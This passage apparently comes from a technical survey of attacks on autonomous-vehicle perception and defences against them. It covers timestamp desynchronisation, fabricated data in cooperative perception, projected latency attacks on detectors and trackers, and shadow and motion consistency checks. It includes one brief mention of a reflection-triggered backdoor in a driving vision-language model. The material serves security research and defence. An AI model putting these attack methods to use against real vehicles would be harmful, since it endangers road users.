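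The attacker first needs access to the car's internal network, for example through the diagnostic port, a vulnerable entertainment system, a malicious update or the supply chain. The attacker can then disrupt the clock that the car's computers share, forge timestamps on a compromised sensor computer, or impersonate a sensor and resend its old data with new timestamps. Impersonation works if the messaging software does not authenticate senders, and ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework, does not authenticate them by default.

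The table shows detection scores for cars, out of 100, when the data arrive one frame late.

| Detector | No delay | Camera delayed | LiDAR delayed | Both delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet | 84.1 | almost unchanged | 9.7 | about the same as LiDAR delay alone |
| BEVFusion | 88.8 | about 82 | 30.5 | 9.6 |

The detector may have found the cars and still scored low because it put their boxes in the wrong place. At 10 scans per second, a car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 metres between frames. If a scoring rule requires 70 percent overlap, a box around a 4.5-metre parked car fails once it is 0.8 metres out of place along the car's length. Shahriar and colleagues observed both displaced boxes, which still give the planner some warning, and missed objects, which give it none.

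Object tracking depended more on the camera. When camera data arrived three frames late, one tracker's accuracy score for cars fell by 73 percent. Delaying both sensors by a constant five frames reduced the score by 1.4 percent, but random delays of up to five frames reduced it by 60.5 percent because they disrupted the order of the data.

In a driving simulation with Autoware, old LiDAR data caused the car to fail to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another run, the car braked for a vehicle that had already passed. A bench test with networked computers and recorded sensor data confirmed that an attacker could disrupt the shared clock. The researchers did not test the attack on a real vehicle, where unpredictable network delays could make the attack harder to control. The recordings also had low frame rates, so one frame of delay lasted longer than it would in a faster system.

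The proposed detector measures how well camera and LiDAR features match across three consecutive pairs and looks for patterns that differ from normal driving. Its AUC, the probability that it rates an attacked sample as more suspicious than a normal one, was 0.97 and 0.99 on two datasets for constant delays, but 0.92 and 0.88 for random delays. At 10 pairs per second, even a 1 percent false alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every 10 seconds, so the car would need further evidence before reacting.

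The researchers also recommend cryptographically signed timestamps from hardware clocks, message sequence numbers and several independent time sources. Signatures stop an outsider from impersonating the LiDAR, but a compromised sensor computer with access to the signing key could still sign a false time. Comparing several time sources addresses the case where uncompromised computers sign the wrong time because their shared clock is wrong.

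### What certified fusion can guarantee

A defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one, so certified fusion aims for a mathematical proof that covers every attack within a stated limit.

For example, if an attacker falsifies one of three position estimates, the median's error is no greater than the larger error of the other two. This is because the false value either lies between the other two or is the highest or lowest, in which case one of the other two is the median. With errors of 0.1 metres for LiDAR, 0.2 metres for a camera-based estimate and 5 metres for a spoofed satellite receiver, all in the same direction, the median is off by 0.2 metres. It would still be off by 0.2 metres if the satellite error were 500 metres. More generally, the median of 2k + 1 estimates tolerates up to k false ones.

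The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the honest sources. On the featureless road where the LiDAR error grows to 2 metres, the median in this example is also off by 2 metres. The guarantee also assumes that one attack cannot corrupt two sources. A false satellite signal may corrupt both the satellite and LiDAR positions if the car uses satellite data to correct its LiDAR scans, and an attack on a shared clock could affect every source.

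Proofs for neural networks need a different approach, because an image and a point cloud are not single values that software can put in order. One option is to run the network many times, each time on a small random sample of camera pixels and LiDAR measurements, and take a majority vote. Runs that happen to avoid all the altered data give the same answer as they would without an attack. The attack can therefore change the vote share by at most

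1 − (1 − a)^m × (1 − b)^n

where a and b are the shares of camera and LiDAR data that the attacker has altered, and m and n are the numbers of pixels and LiDAR measurements sampled in each run.

If an attacker alters 1 percent of the LiDAR measurements and none of the pixels, and each run samples 50 LiDAR measurements, the vote share can change by at most 39.5 percentage points. An attack therefore cannot have reversed the majority if more than 89.5 percent of the votes are for a pedestrian being present. But flooding a 60-degree sector of a full-circle scan alters about a sixth of the measurements. The vote share could then change by more than 99.9 percentage points, which is too much for the proof to guarantee any result.

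Smaller samples tolerate more tampering but contain less information about a distant pedestrian. Voting also takes time. At one millisecond each, 100 sequential runs would use the entire 100-millisecond limit for immediate control, and the measured vote share would still be an estimate.

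## What new attacks arise when vehicles and roadside units share data?

Cooperative perception lets a car use data from sensors on other vehicles and at the roadside, so it can learn about a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. It also lets an attacker deceive the car without aiming anything at its sensors. Liu and colleagues describe a false message reporting that a pedestrian behind a bus is about to enter the road, which could make the car brake hard when no one is there. The car cannot disprove the message with its own sensors because they cannot see behind the bus, and shared data is most useful for such hidden areas.

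In a data fabrication attack, the attacker typically controls one of the vehicles sharing data, including its software and radio, and uses it to send false data to a nearby victim.

### Points, features and detections

Vehicles can share data at three stages of processing. They can send raw LiDAR points, which the receiver adds to its own point cloud before looking for objects. They can send features, the grid of numbers that a neural network calculates partway through detection. Each cell in the grid describes a patch of ground seen from above. Or they can send finished detections, a list of boxes with positions and confidence scores.

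Raw points need the most bandwidth. A LiDAR scan takes up about 4 megabytes, according to *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025), so one car sending ten scans per second needs 320 megabits per second. Detections need very little bandwidth but leave out most of what the sensor measured. Most recent research uses features as a compromise.

The format of the shared data also affects what an attacker can fake. To be physically plausible, raw LiDAR points must lie in directions in which the sensor fires, and a solid object must hide whatever is behind it. A receiver can check these rules, but an attacker can satisfy them by using ray casting, which calculates where the laser pulses would hit an imaginary object.

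Features have no direct physical meaning, so a receiver can only check that the numbers are within the normal range and resemble those from other vehicles. To design false features, an attacker needs a copy of the neural network. A participating vehicle usually has one, because sharing features is simplest when every vehicle runs the same network.

Adding a false detection is easiest, since it is only a box with a position. Hiding an object by altering shared detections is much harder, because leaving it off one sender's list does not remove it from the others. An attacker can still change the object's reported position. Software that merges overlapping boxes usually keeps the one with the highest confidence score, so a displaced box with a high score can replace the correct box, as Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) point out in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*.

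*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) is the first comprehensive study of these attacks. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded in simulated traffic with three to five connected vehicles, one of which was the attacker's. Injection counted as successful if the victim detected any object overlapping the chosen spot, and removal counted as successful if no detection overlapped the real object.

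| Shared data | Injection success | Removal success |
|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 86% | 87% |
| Features | 90% | 99% |
| Finished detections | 99% | 0.3% |

### What a digital signature proves

Security standards for vehicle communication use digital signatures. The sender signs each message with a secret key, and receivers check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the message came from the holder of the key and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that its content is true.

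In a data fabrication attack, the attacker changes the data before the vehicle signs it, so the signature is valid. An attacker could achieve the same result without breaking into the vehicle by using a laser to create false points in its LiDAR data, which the vehicle would then sign. Signatures are still necessary because without them anyone with a radio could send false data.

A trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor, could make it harder to tamper with sensor data before it is signed. However, it needs dedicated hardware, and Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider proving that it is intact too slow for real-time sharing. Receivers therefore also have to check a message's content against other evidence.

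### Tests with three vehicles and a map of free space

An attacker has little time because a LiDAR typically completes a scan every 100 milliseconds. Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore prepared each attack from the previous scan and moved the result to where the target would be next. A computer installed in a car took 89 milliseconds on average to prepare false features. The attacks still succeeded at least 60 percent of the time when the researchers dropped 10 percent of all messages.

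The team also recorded data from three cars at Mcity, a test site with real roads, and replayed eight scenarios with the attacks added. In one, the victim was turning right. False raw points made a nonexistent vehicle appear to cross its path in 76 percent of frames over 5 seconds, and Baidu's Apollo software stopped the car to give way. In another, the victim was pulling out of a parking place while a vehicle approached from behind. The attack hid that vehicle for the first 45 of 50 frames. It reappeared too late for the victim to stop, and Apollo reported a collision in the replay.

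The researchers' defence, called CAD, has each vehicle share a simple map that marks the road around it as free, occupied or unknown. A map takes up about 10 kilobytes, roughly one four-hundredth of a raw scan. The receiver merges the maps and compares them with the objects it has detected:

invented objects = detected boxes that overlap free space

hidden objects = occupied space outside every detected box

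The paper reports that CAD detected 91.5 percent of attacks with a false positive rate of 3 percent, but its breakdown of the simulated attacks shows detection rates between 81 and 84 percent. Wang and colleagues say that CAD catches only about 40 percent of removal attacks, but the figure they rely on also includes objects that the detector missed without an attack, many of them beyond the range of the maps.

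In the replayed scenarios, CAD raised an alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. A car at 60 km/h travels 25 metres in that time and needs about 20 metres to stop, so it could stop in time if it brakes almost at once. CAD takes 92 milliseconds, which is feasible only because it runs alongside normal detection.

The defence works only if at least one honest vehicle can see the place under attack. In the simulated traffic, honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6 percent of the area within 30 metres of the victim. Coverage would be lower on a road with few connected cars. Pedestrians are harder to protect than vehicles, because the conflict a small object creates can be no larger than ordinary errors in the maps. The false positive rate for pedestrians was about 12 percentage points higher.

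### Capturing the victim's attention

Many systems that share features combine them with an attention mechanism, which gives each vehicle's data a weight at every location. The weights add up to 1 and depend on how relevant the network judges each contribution to be. SOMBRA, the attack developed by Wang and colleagues, makes false features look highly relevant. If N vehicles start with equal scores and the attacker raises its own by Δ, its weight becomes

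weight = e^Δ / (e^Δ + N − 1)

With five vehicles, an increase of 3 raises the attacker's weight from 20 to 83 percent, so the attacker's data largely determines the result even though the other four vehicles contradict it.

In tests on simulated data, SOMBRA hid a chosen object from the victim in 97 to nearly 100 percent of frames on three networks and in 78 percent on a fourth, even though the victim's own sensors could detect the object. The attack needed no data from the other honest vehicles. An earlier method succeeded in 1 to 15 percent of frames on three of these networks and in almost 100 percent on the other.

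The same team's defence, LUCIA, reduces the weight of any vehicle whose features differ from everyone else's. In simplified form,

trust in vehicle i = 1 − softmax(Dᵢ)

where Dᵢ is the total difference between that vehicle's features and the others'. Softmax turns these totals into shares that add up to 1, with most going to the largest total. A single attacker's trust therefore falls close to zero. LUCIA needs about a millisecond, whereas ROBOSAC, an earlier defence that repeatedly tests random groups of vehicles, needs 0.3 to 1 second.

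With LUCIA, the victim detected the target again in 86 to 95 percent of cases when its own sensors could see it, but in only 38 to 72 percent when they could not. In the second situation, another honest vehicle still has to see the object, because ignoring the attacker's data does not supply the missing information. When the attacker knew about LUCIA and imitated the victim's features, the rate for visible targets was 87 to 90 percent on three networks and 56 percent on the fourth.

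The formula may also be weak against groups of attackers. Because the shares add up to 1, two equally suspicious attackers would each keep a trust score of about 0.5. Wang and colleagues tested only one attacker and leave collusion to future work. In *GLST*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that several attackers can resemble one another closely enough to form a false majority, even without coordinating. So their defence also compares each contribution with the layout the victim's own sensors show. With four attackers, its detection score was 0.69 out of 1 under a lenient rule that accepts a box with 30 percent overlap.

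### Blind areas and small shifts

An attacker can also target areas the victim cannot see, where it has no data of its own to check against. *GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the victim's shared features to work out where these areas are. The attacker then concentrates the errors there, because a new object could plausibly be a real one that only other participants can see.

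Their defence, also called GCP, adds a check over time that learns how objects normally move between frames and looks for abnormal motion in the victim's blind areas. A statistical test combines this check with a comparison of the current frame. GCP improved detection precision over earlier defences by up to 34.69 percent under the blind-area attack. The gain was 5 to 8 percent against other attacks, so the check over time helps most against the attack the team designed it for.

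Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that blind-area attacks often have little effect on driving because the false objects tend to be far away. In a typical case, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim. Their attack, PosePert, shifts the apparent position of a real vehicle that the victim can see, by no more than half a metre per frame.

CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 square metres. If the attacker moves a 4-metre car half a metre sideways, the false box covers only 2 square metres of free road, so CAD misses it. LUCIA also misses the shift because it averages differences over about 140,000 locations, and the attack changes only around 50 of them.

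Tracking and prediction then enlarge the error. Three shifted frames can make a car that is driving straight appear to drift towards the victim's lane, and the prediction software extends that drift over the next 2 seconds. On simulated data, the predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim in 19 to 50 percent of scenarios, depending on the network and on what the attacker knew. On recordings from real vehicles, the share was 7 to 11 percent, probably partly because those vehicles were farther apart to begin with.

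The team also ran closed-loop tests in a driving simulator. In 9 of 12 runs, the victim braked on a clear road because a car in the next lane seemed to be moving into its lane. It lost about half its speed in one second on average. In the opposite attack, a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane seemed to be out of the way, and the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. Only the victim and the attacker shared data in these tests, so there was no data from an honest third vehicle to contradict the false position.

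PoseGuard, a defence by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, checks objects individually. It selects those that could affect the car's planned path, keeps the ones where the car's own detection and the shared detection disagree, and compares the vehicles' features only around them. The check adds less than 5 milliseconds.

| Defence | Half-metre shifts detected, simulated data | Half-metre shifts detected, real recordings |
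|---|---|---|
| CAD | 5–13% | 6–7% |
| LUCIA | 5–9% | 4% |
| PoseGuard | 58–84% | 49–53% |

These rates allow 5 percent false positives. At 10 frames per second, that is on average one false alarm every 2 seconds for each object that reaches the final comparison.

PoseGuard is also less effective against weaker attacks. PosePert normally multiplies its false features by 2 or 3 to outweigh data from honest vehicles, and PoseGuard detects the unusually large numbers. In single-frame tests on simulated data without this amplification, PoseGuard caught only 9 to 15 percent of attacks, and 42 to 68 percent of attacks still moved the object close to the chosen position. The authors present this as a trade-off for the attacker, but attacks without amplification remain a serious gap in the defence.

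### Making an honest vehicle look like a liar

More sensitive checks create another vulnerability. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrustFlip, an attack that sends no false messages. The attacker places an object on or beside the road that LiDAR detectors recognise from some directions but miss from others. A hollow structure can have this effect because laser pulses pass through it from one side and reflect off it from another. One honest vehicle then fails to report an object that the others detect, and the defence wrongly flags it as dishonest.

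The attack made defences flag or suppress the chosen vehicle in up to 88 percent of scenarios. Detection precision fell by up to 6 percentage points. This average loss is modest, and it matters most if the excluded vehicle was the only one with a view of a hazard. The attacker must know the detection network and the defence in advance. Full-size prototypes produced the intended LiDAR readings, but the attack on the defences was tested on existing datasets.

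As a partial remedy, each vehicle can mark areas where its own data is ambiguous, and the defence can leave those areas out when it calculates trust. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35 to 100 percent. However, a dishonest vehicle could mark an area to exempt it from checking, so the marks also need scrutiny.

### When a roadside server merges the data

A roadside server can merge the data once for all cars and send them the result, instead of each car merging the data it receives. The server has a wider view than any single car and can avoid lengthy negotiation between vehicles. It can also stop an attacker from sending different false data to different cars, a tactic that Zhang, Jin and colleagues identify as a way around majority voting.

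However, every car then depends on the same server. An attacker who controls the server can change the merged result after all the consistency checks, and the server will sign it with a valid key. If 1,200 connected cars an hour pass a junction, a false object that lasts one minute reaches about 20 of them. Cars that receive only a finished list of objects cannot tell whether the underlying data supported it. Sending CAD's small maps with the list would give the cars some evidence to check, but a compromised server could falsify the maps too unless the vehicles that made them had signed them.

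An attacker may not need to break into the server. In their overview, Liu, Luo and colleagues point out that roadside cameras and LiDARs are easier targets than those on cars because they do not move. A laser attacker can aim at a fixed sensor once, without the automatic tracking that a moving car requires. Deceiving a single roadside sensor can mislead every car that uses its data. They base these arguments on how the system works and do not measure how often such attacks would succeed.

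A compromised roadside unit can also give attackers a way into the road operator's internal network. Attackers can send messages that overload a car's computer, as in *CP-FREEZER* (2025), or poison model updates if the unit helps train a shared model. Later sections cover the last two attacks.

### Roadside data as a defence

Trusted roadside data can expose several of the sensor attacks described earlier. *Infrastructure-Aided Defense for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a short 2022 study by Luo, Wang and colleagues, divides the cases by what the attacker falsifies.

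Signs and traffic lights are the simplest case. The road authority already knows the speed limit and controls the lights, so it can transmit this information before the car needs it. A projected or altered sign would then conflict with the official message.

To detect vehicles and pedestrians, the roadside unit needs its own sensors and a fast connection, since an old detection can mislead the car. Roadside sensing can improve detection greatly. *CoInfra* (2025), a roadside sensing platform tested in bad weather, found that combining several roadside stations helped most with sparse and safety-critical objects, especially pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

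Roadside sensors can also check a car's position. A roadside unit sends out the locations of all the vehicles it sees, and the car compares its own estimate with the matching entry. The method assumes that the car's position is correct at first contact, because the car must identify which entry is its own. Nearby vehicles could also compare their raw satellite signals to detect spoofing. Real signals differ from place to place, whereas a single spoofing transmitter tends to give receivers several metres apart the same position.

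Roadside sensors need to be precise to detect a drift, because 0.29 metres is enough to touch the lane line. On a 1-kilometre road with full roadside coverage, Luo and colleagues measured median position errors of 0.68 and 0.82 metres with two detection programs. A third had a median error of 0.22 metres, but only on a stretch close to the sensors, and many of its errors could still have exceeded 0.29 metres. Sensors with errors this large could help to catch a spoofed position that puts the car in the oncoming lane, 2.4 metres away, but they would often miss the smaller drift. These detection programs are several years old, so current ones may do better.

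### How much sharing takes place

The risk depends on how many cars act on shared sensor data, and there is little evidence of that number. The mobile industry standardised direct communication between vehicles in 2017, and companies have since run road trials in Germany, France, the United States and Japan. In May 2026, Zhang, Zhang and Mao wrote that investment by Huawei, Intel, Bosch, Infineon and Qualcomm was driving real deployment, but they did not say how many vehicles or roadside units had been deployed. They tested open-source research software and noted that commercial systems may have undisclosed defences.

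Attacks such as SOMBRA and PosePert work only against cars that merge one another's features and drive on the result. Many connected-vehicle systems exchange only simple messages about each vehicle's own position and movement. An attacker can falsify these messages, but they contain no LiDAR points or features. The number of connected cars therefore overstates how many are vulnerable to such attacks.

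## Can an attacker make the on-board computer too slow to react?

A latency attack delays the car's software instead of making its output wrong. The attacker exploits processing steps whose running time depends on what the sensors detect. The sensor data stay current, unlike in an attack that misaligns sensor streams, but take too long to process.

### Why some scenes take longer

A camera detector's neural network usually does the same amount of arithmetic for an empty road as for a crowded one, but the work that follows varies. The network tends to mark each object with several overlapping boxes, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. *Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides this step into four tasks: discard low-confidence boxes, sort the rest by confidence, calculate how much each pair overlaps, and delete the duplicates.

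Comparing every pair among n boxes takes

n × (n − 1) / 2

comparisons. That is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 50 million for 10,000, so 100 times as many boxes mean about 10,000 times as much work. Normally the software does far less, because each deleted duplicate drops out of the later comparisons. An attacker therefore tries to create many confident boxes that barely overlap. The search for a suitable pattern works as it does for adversarial patches, except that the loss rewards the number of boxes above the confidence threshold.

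Tracking software has a similar weakness. It compares each new detection with each object it is already following, called a track, so N detections and M tracks require N × M comparisons. Finding the best overall match can take time proportional to the cube of N or M, whichever is larger. False tracks also accumulate, because the software keeps a lost track for a while in case the object reappears. If it accepts 100 detections per frame and keeps lost tracks for 30 frames, false objects that keep changing position could create almost 3,000 tracks.

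LiDAR detectors first convert raw points into a form that the network can use. This conversion blocks the usual optimisation method, which needs to calculate how a small change in the input affects the result. SlowLiDAR, a 2023 attack, made that calculation possible by using smooth approximations of the conversion. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that the attack significantly slowed six LiDAR detection pipelines. The test altered point cloud data digitally and did not involve firing a laser at a sensor.

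### From a slow step to a missed deadline

If a step normally takes up a share f of the processing time and an attack makes it A times slower, the total time is multiplied by

1 + f × (A − 1)

Suppose processing takes 20 of the 100 milliseconds available for immediate control, and tracking takes 2 of those 20. Tracking would have to take more than 41 times as long before the car missed its deadline.

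SlowTrack, a 2024 digital attack on camera images, made tracking 454 times slower on average but the whole camera pipeline only 28 times slower. In a later test on a Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer, the number of tracks rose from about 21 to 1,678 and tracking time rose 43-fold, from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on the hardware and software. In simulations with Baidu's Apollo driving software, SlowTrack made about 95 percent of cars crash, compared with 30 percent for earlier attacks.

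*Overload* reports that single images took up to ten times longer to process on an Nvidia NX, another small edge computer. This attack was also digital. Anyone who can alter images between the camera and the detector could also blank them out, so digital results are better evidence of a weakness than of a practical threat.

### Projected patterns

An early attempt with printed patches produced a delay of 0.03 seconds, no longer than normal processing. Two later attacks used projectors. One of them, *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), projected patterns that created phantom objects on surfaces near the car. The attack was meant mainly to fill the tracker, because detectors usually limit how many boxes they output. The delay averaged 2.5 seconds across several perception systems and three hardware set-ups. In simulation, the attack's success rate averaged 97 percent, with success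 defined as an effect on driving such as a collision or a missed stop sign.

In *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, Muller, Song and colleagues describe DetStorm, an attack that adapts to a changing scene. The attacker's camera films the surroundings, and software divides the view into zones such as walls, roads and cars. A projector then shows a pattern prepared in advance for each type of surface. A laptop updated the projection about 29 times per second.

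The team carried out 34 attacks on a real vehicle in residential and commercial areas. A human operator stayed in control, and the team measured the delays by replaying the recordings while the vehicle was stationary. The table shows how long detection and tracking took on five processors.

| Processor | Without attack | Average under attack | Maximum under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 s | 7.17 s | 8.1 s |
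| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 s | 3.2 s | 6.05 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti (in the test vehicle) | 0.06 s | 1.79 s | 3 s |
| RTX 3070 | 0.03 s | 0.18 s | 0.6 s |
| RTX 3080 | 0.01 s | 0.17 s | 0.56 s |

The 8.1-second delay comes from a small embedded board that exceeds the 100-millisecond limit even without an attack. On the test vehicle's own processor, the longest delay was 3 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 50 metres. On the two fastest processors, the delay averaged less than 0.2 seconds, or about 3 metres of travel at the same speed.

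Limited edge hardware makes the delay worse because it has less spare computing power and often slower access to memory. Compressing the neural network made detection and tracking 7.6 percent faster in normal conditions but 8.1 percent slower under attack, since most of the delay arose after the network had finished.

In a simulation with Autoware, a delay of 0.27 seconds or more stopped the camera system from responding to a vehicle that blocked a junction. In clear weather, the LiDAR detected the vehicle at the last moment and the car braked hard. When rain kept the LiDAR from detecting the vehicle, the car crashed every time.

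The attacker needs to know the exact detection model, because patterns made for one version of the YOLO detector did not slow down other versions, or even larger or smaller variants of the same version. Delays rose sharply only when the attacker could project onto about 60 percent of the camera's view. The patterns were on average 81 percent brighter than their surroundings. A narrow street at night therefore suits this attack much better than an open road in daylight.

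### Overloading shared perception

An attacker who shares data with the car can slow its computer without a projector. In *CP-FREEZER*, a compromised vehicle sends false features that make the victim's network report boxes all over the scene. The attack keeps the boxes small and at plausible heights so that simple checks do not discard them. The attacker has white-box access to the victim's network and predicts the victim's current features from the previous frame, as in the data fabrication attacks described earlier.

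The researchers ran the attack on a real vehicle's computer, using a public dataset instead of live driving and radio messages. With one fusion method, CoAlign, the attack raised the average processing time from 0.05 to 4.1 seconds per frame. The average increase calculated frame by frame was 91 times. The other three methods took between 1 and 3 seconds. The researchers counted an attack as successful if processing took more than 1.5 seconds, which happened in 97 to 100 percent of frames with three of the four methods and 15 percent with the other.

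Hardware again made a large difference. On an RTX 4090, a much faster graphics processor, CoAlign still took 1.7 seconds under attack, but the other methods exceeded 1.5 seconds in at most about 1 percent of frames. Even so, those methods averaged 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, far beyond the limit for immediate control.

These delays come from surprisingly few boxes. CoAlign produced about 1,600 candidates under attack, which form 1.3 million pairs. A delay of 4 seconds is about 3 microseconds per pair, so more efficient software could probably reduce it considerably. The attacker also has limited time to prepare a message. The attack used ten optimisation steps, and the paper reports 50 milliseconds per iteration. If each step takes that long, preparing a message takes half a second, or the time of five LiDAR scans.

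### A sceptical retest

*Latency NMS Attacks* re-examined, in realistic settings, four published camera attacks on duplicate removal, including *Overload*, and found that they had very limited effects. According to Gu, Gao and colleagues, the attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or sizes, and general-purpose patterns made for one driving dataset failed on another.

The result also depended on which processor removed the duplicate boxes. On a graphics processor, the delay would not exceed a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds, even with the most boxes the detectors could produce. On a general-purpose processor, it could reach 2 seconds with YOLOv5, which passes on up to 25,000 boxes, but stayed below half a second with the newer YOLOv8, which passes on up to 8,000.

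These times come from artificial sets of boxes, not from running every attack on every device. They are also hard to reconcile with DetStorm's results, in which duplicate removal ran on graphics processors and caused an average of 41 percent of the delay. At that share, it would account for more than a second of the longest delay on the test vehicle's processor. The retest did not include DetStorm, so it does not settle the disagreement.

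### Detectors without duplicate removal

Some newer detectors learn to output a single box per object, so they need no duplicate removal. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, attacked three of them on a Jetson AGX Orin. The attacks changed detection time by no more than 1 percent, but phantom detections still slowed the tracker.

The attack was digital and white-box. When it changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice, total processing time with a common tracker rose by 9 to 47 percent, and no frame missed the 33-millisecond deadline. With changes four times as large and a different tracker, total processing was up to 13.5 times slower and every frame missed the deadline. Removing the duplicate check therefore eliminates one weakness but still lets an attacker slow the tracker, although the measured effect of a subtle attack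 is small.

Fixed-time processing would go further by taking equally long for every scene. An empty road would then take as long to process as the busiest scene the designers allow for. But a fixed number of operations can still take varying amounts of time, because programs compete for memory and processors.

There is little evidence about production cars. The driving tests used Apollo, Autoware and research software in simulation, and none of the perception attacks that Gu, Gao and colleagues compare received a full on-road test. A manufacturer that limits the number of boxes and tracks, and tests its computer at those limits, may already be well protected.

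End-to-end driving networks may not have separate steps for removing duplicate detections and tracking objects, and Muller and colleagues consider it unclear how latency attacks would affect them. Models that generate their output piece by piece have a different weakness, because longer outputs take more time. The survey identifies one latency attack on vision-language models for driving, a backdoor activated by reflections in the image. Limiting the output length would also limit this delay, but it could cut off a legitimate answer.

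### What the defences give up

The most direct defence is to limit the number of boxes or tracks, but the limit has to come before the slow step. Limiting the boxes that enter duplicate removal reduces the number of comparisons, while limiting the boxes that leave it helps only the tracker, where false tracks can still build up over several frames. In the retest, lowering the output limit from 300 boxes to 10 left 6 to 8 boxes under attack, compared with 5 normally. A busy junction can easily contain more than 10 road users, so that limit would make the car miss real ones.

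If the phantoms have higher confidence scores than a real pedestrian, a strict limit on the number of input boxes keeps the phantoms and drops the pedestrian. Muller and colleagues found that delays fell quickly when the limit was below 3,000 boxes, but they warn that low limits make this replacement easier. Raising the confidence threshold also removes real detections. A threshold of 0.4 removed a third of them, and 0.5 removed 71 percent.

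In *TrackFlood*, a limit of 10 detections reduced one detector's slowdown from 8 percent to 1 percent but discarded 58 percent of its detections in normal images. The attack caused no missed deadlines, so the reduced slowdown does not justify losing those detections.

TrackShield (2026) limits what enters each matching step inside the tracker and deletes likely phantoms. Against SlowTrack, it cut tracking time from 140 to 6 milliseconds and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline from 100 to 0.7 percent. It added only about a millisecond per frame. However, it does not restore tracking accuracy, which SlowTrack almost destroys, so the car gets timely but unreliable results.

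A time limit stops processing at the deadline, whatever caused the delay. The result is then partial or missing, so the car needs a safe way to continue without a complete one.

*Can't Slow me Down* (2024) trains the detector to ignore phantom objects and matches the training to the number of boxes that the target hardware can process in time. Under attack on a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the detector's speed from 13 to 43 images per second. Developers have to adapt the training to each type of computer, and an attacker who obtains the new model can optimise new patterns against it.

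Retraining the fusion models to resist *CP-FREEZER* left most of them unable to detect anything. The one that still worked remained vulnerable, and the attack increased its processing time about 19-fold. Defences that inspect finished detections act too late, because the attack delays those detections. ROBOSAC restored much of the accuracy, but it repeated the slow step for every group of vehicles it tested, which raised the slowdown for one fusion method from 81-fold to 778-fold.

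## What can a car check in the time it has, and what should it do when a check fails?

A car can test its sensor data against facts that attacks tend to violate. Solid objects block light, a pedestrian cannot keep pace with motorway traffic, and a stop sign should not vanish between two images. Zhang and colleagues explain that such tests often work because most attackers cannot control the false data precisely or cannot sustain it in every frame. But the tests and the driving software must together finish within the 100-millisecond limit for immediate control, and the tests sometimes reject correct data.

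### Shadows behind objects

A solid object stops laser pulses, so a LiDAR normally records nothing on the ground just behind it. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, used this gap, or shadow, to test whether a detected object is real. They found shadows behind 597 of 607 objects in recordings of real traffic. The length of a shadow is

length = d × h / (H − h)

where d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is its height and H is the height of the LiDAR. If the LiDAR is 2 metres above the road, a car 1.5 metres tall whose far side is 8 metres away has a shadow 24 metres long.

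An injected object often lacks a proper shadow, because each false point replaces only the real point in the same direction and the other lidar pulses still reach the road behind the object. Shadow-Catcher scores the points it finds in the expected shadow, giving the most weight to those close to the object and near the shadow's centre line.

The researchers added a false car, pedestrian or cyclist to 600 recorded scenes, 5 to 8 metres ahead. The check flagged 94 percent of the false objects. It also wrongly flagged 6.9 percent of the real ones, typically because something larger stood behind them. Each object took 3 to 21 milliseconds to check on a desktop processor. A real car took about 4.4 milliseconds, so checking 20 cars in turn would take about 88 milliseconds of the 100-millisecond limit.

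These results apply to an attacker who can inject at most 200 points, but later attacks injected far more. Beyond about 10 metres, a LiDAR records so few points that 200 false ones could imitate both an object and its shadow. The check was reliable only within about 10 metres, so it was too short-ranged for a car at 60 km/h, which needs 20 metres to brake.

The check also examines only objects that the detector has found, so it cannot reveal a hidden pedestrian. An attacker can add points to a real pedestrian's shadow so that the software dismisses the person as a phantom. Hau and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognise this attack. Fooling that classifier took at least 200 extra points, which was the most they thought an attacker could inject.

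### Possible motion and agreement between frames

*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, a program that checks whether an object moves like the thing it appears to be. PercepGuard predicts the object's type using only changes in the shape and position of the box around it over several frames, and raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label. If a pattern on the back of a car makes the detector report a person, the box is still wide and moves like a car, so PercepGuard can detect the mismatch.

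PercepGuard caught up to 99 percent of attacks on recorded driving, with a false alarm rate of about 5 percent. In physical tests with patterns shown on a screen or projected, it caught 43 of 45 attacks. It detects only wrong labels, not invented or missing objects. A related program, *VOGUES*, checks whether an object's parts, such as a person's limbs, are where they should be and move consistently. It detected 96.8 percent of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 3.3 percent.

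Another method predicts where each object should be in the next LiDAR scan and compares that with what the detector reports. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a version that took about 24 milliseconds per scan on a desktop computer. Most of that time went to detection and prediction, which a car has to do anyway, and the check itself added about 5 milliseconds.

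An attack can make false motion look smooth, so a check for sudden jumps would have little to detect. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a fixed pattern for the side of a vehicle that looks different as another car approaches. In each of three frames, the detector places the vehicle slightly further sideways, so it seems to be cutting in. On recorded data, this caused hard braking in up to 87.5 percent of cases.

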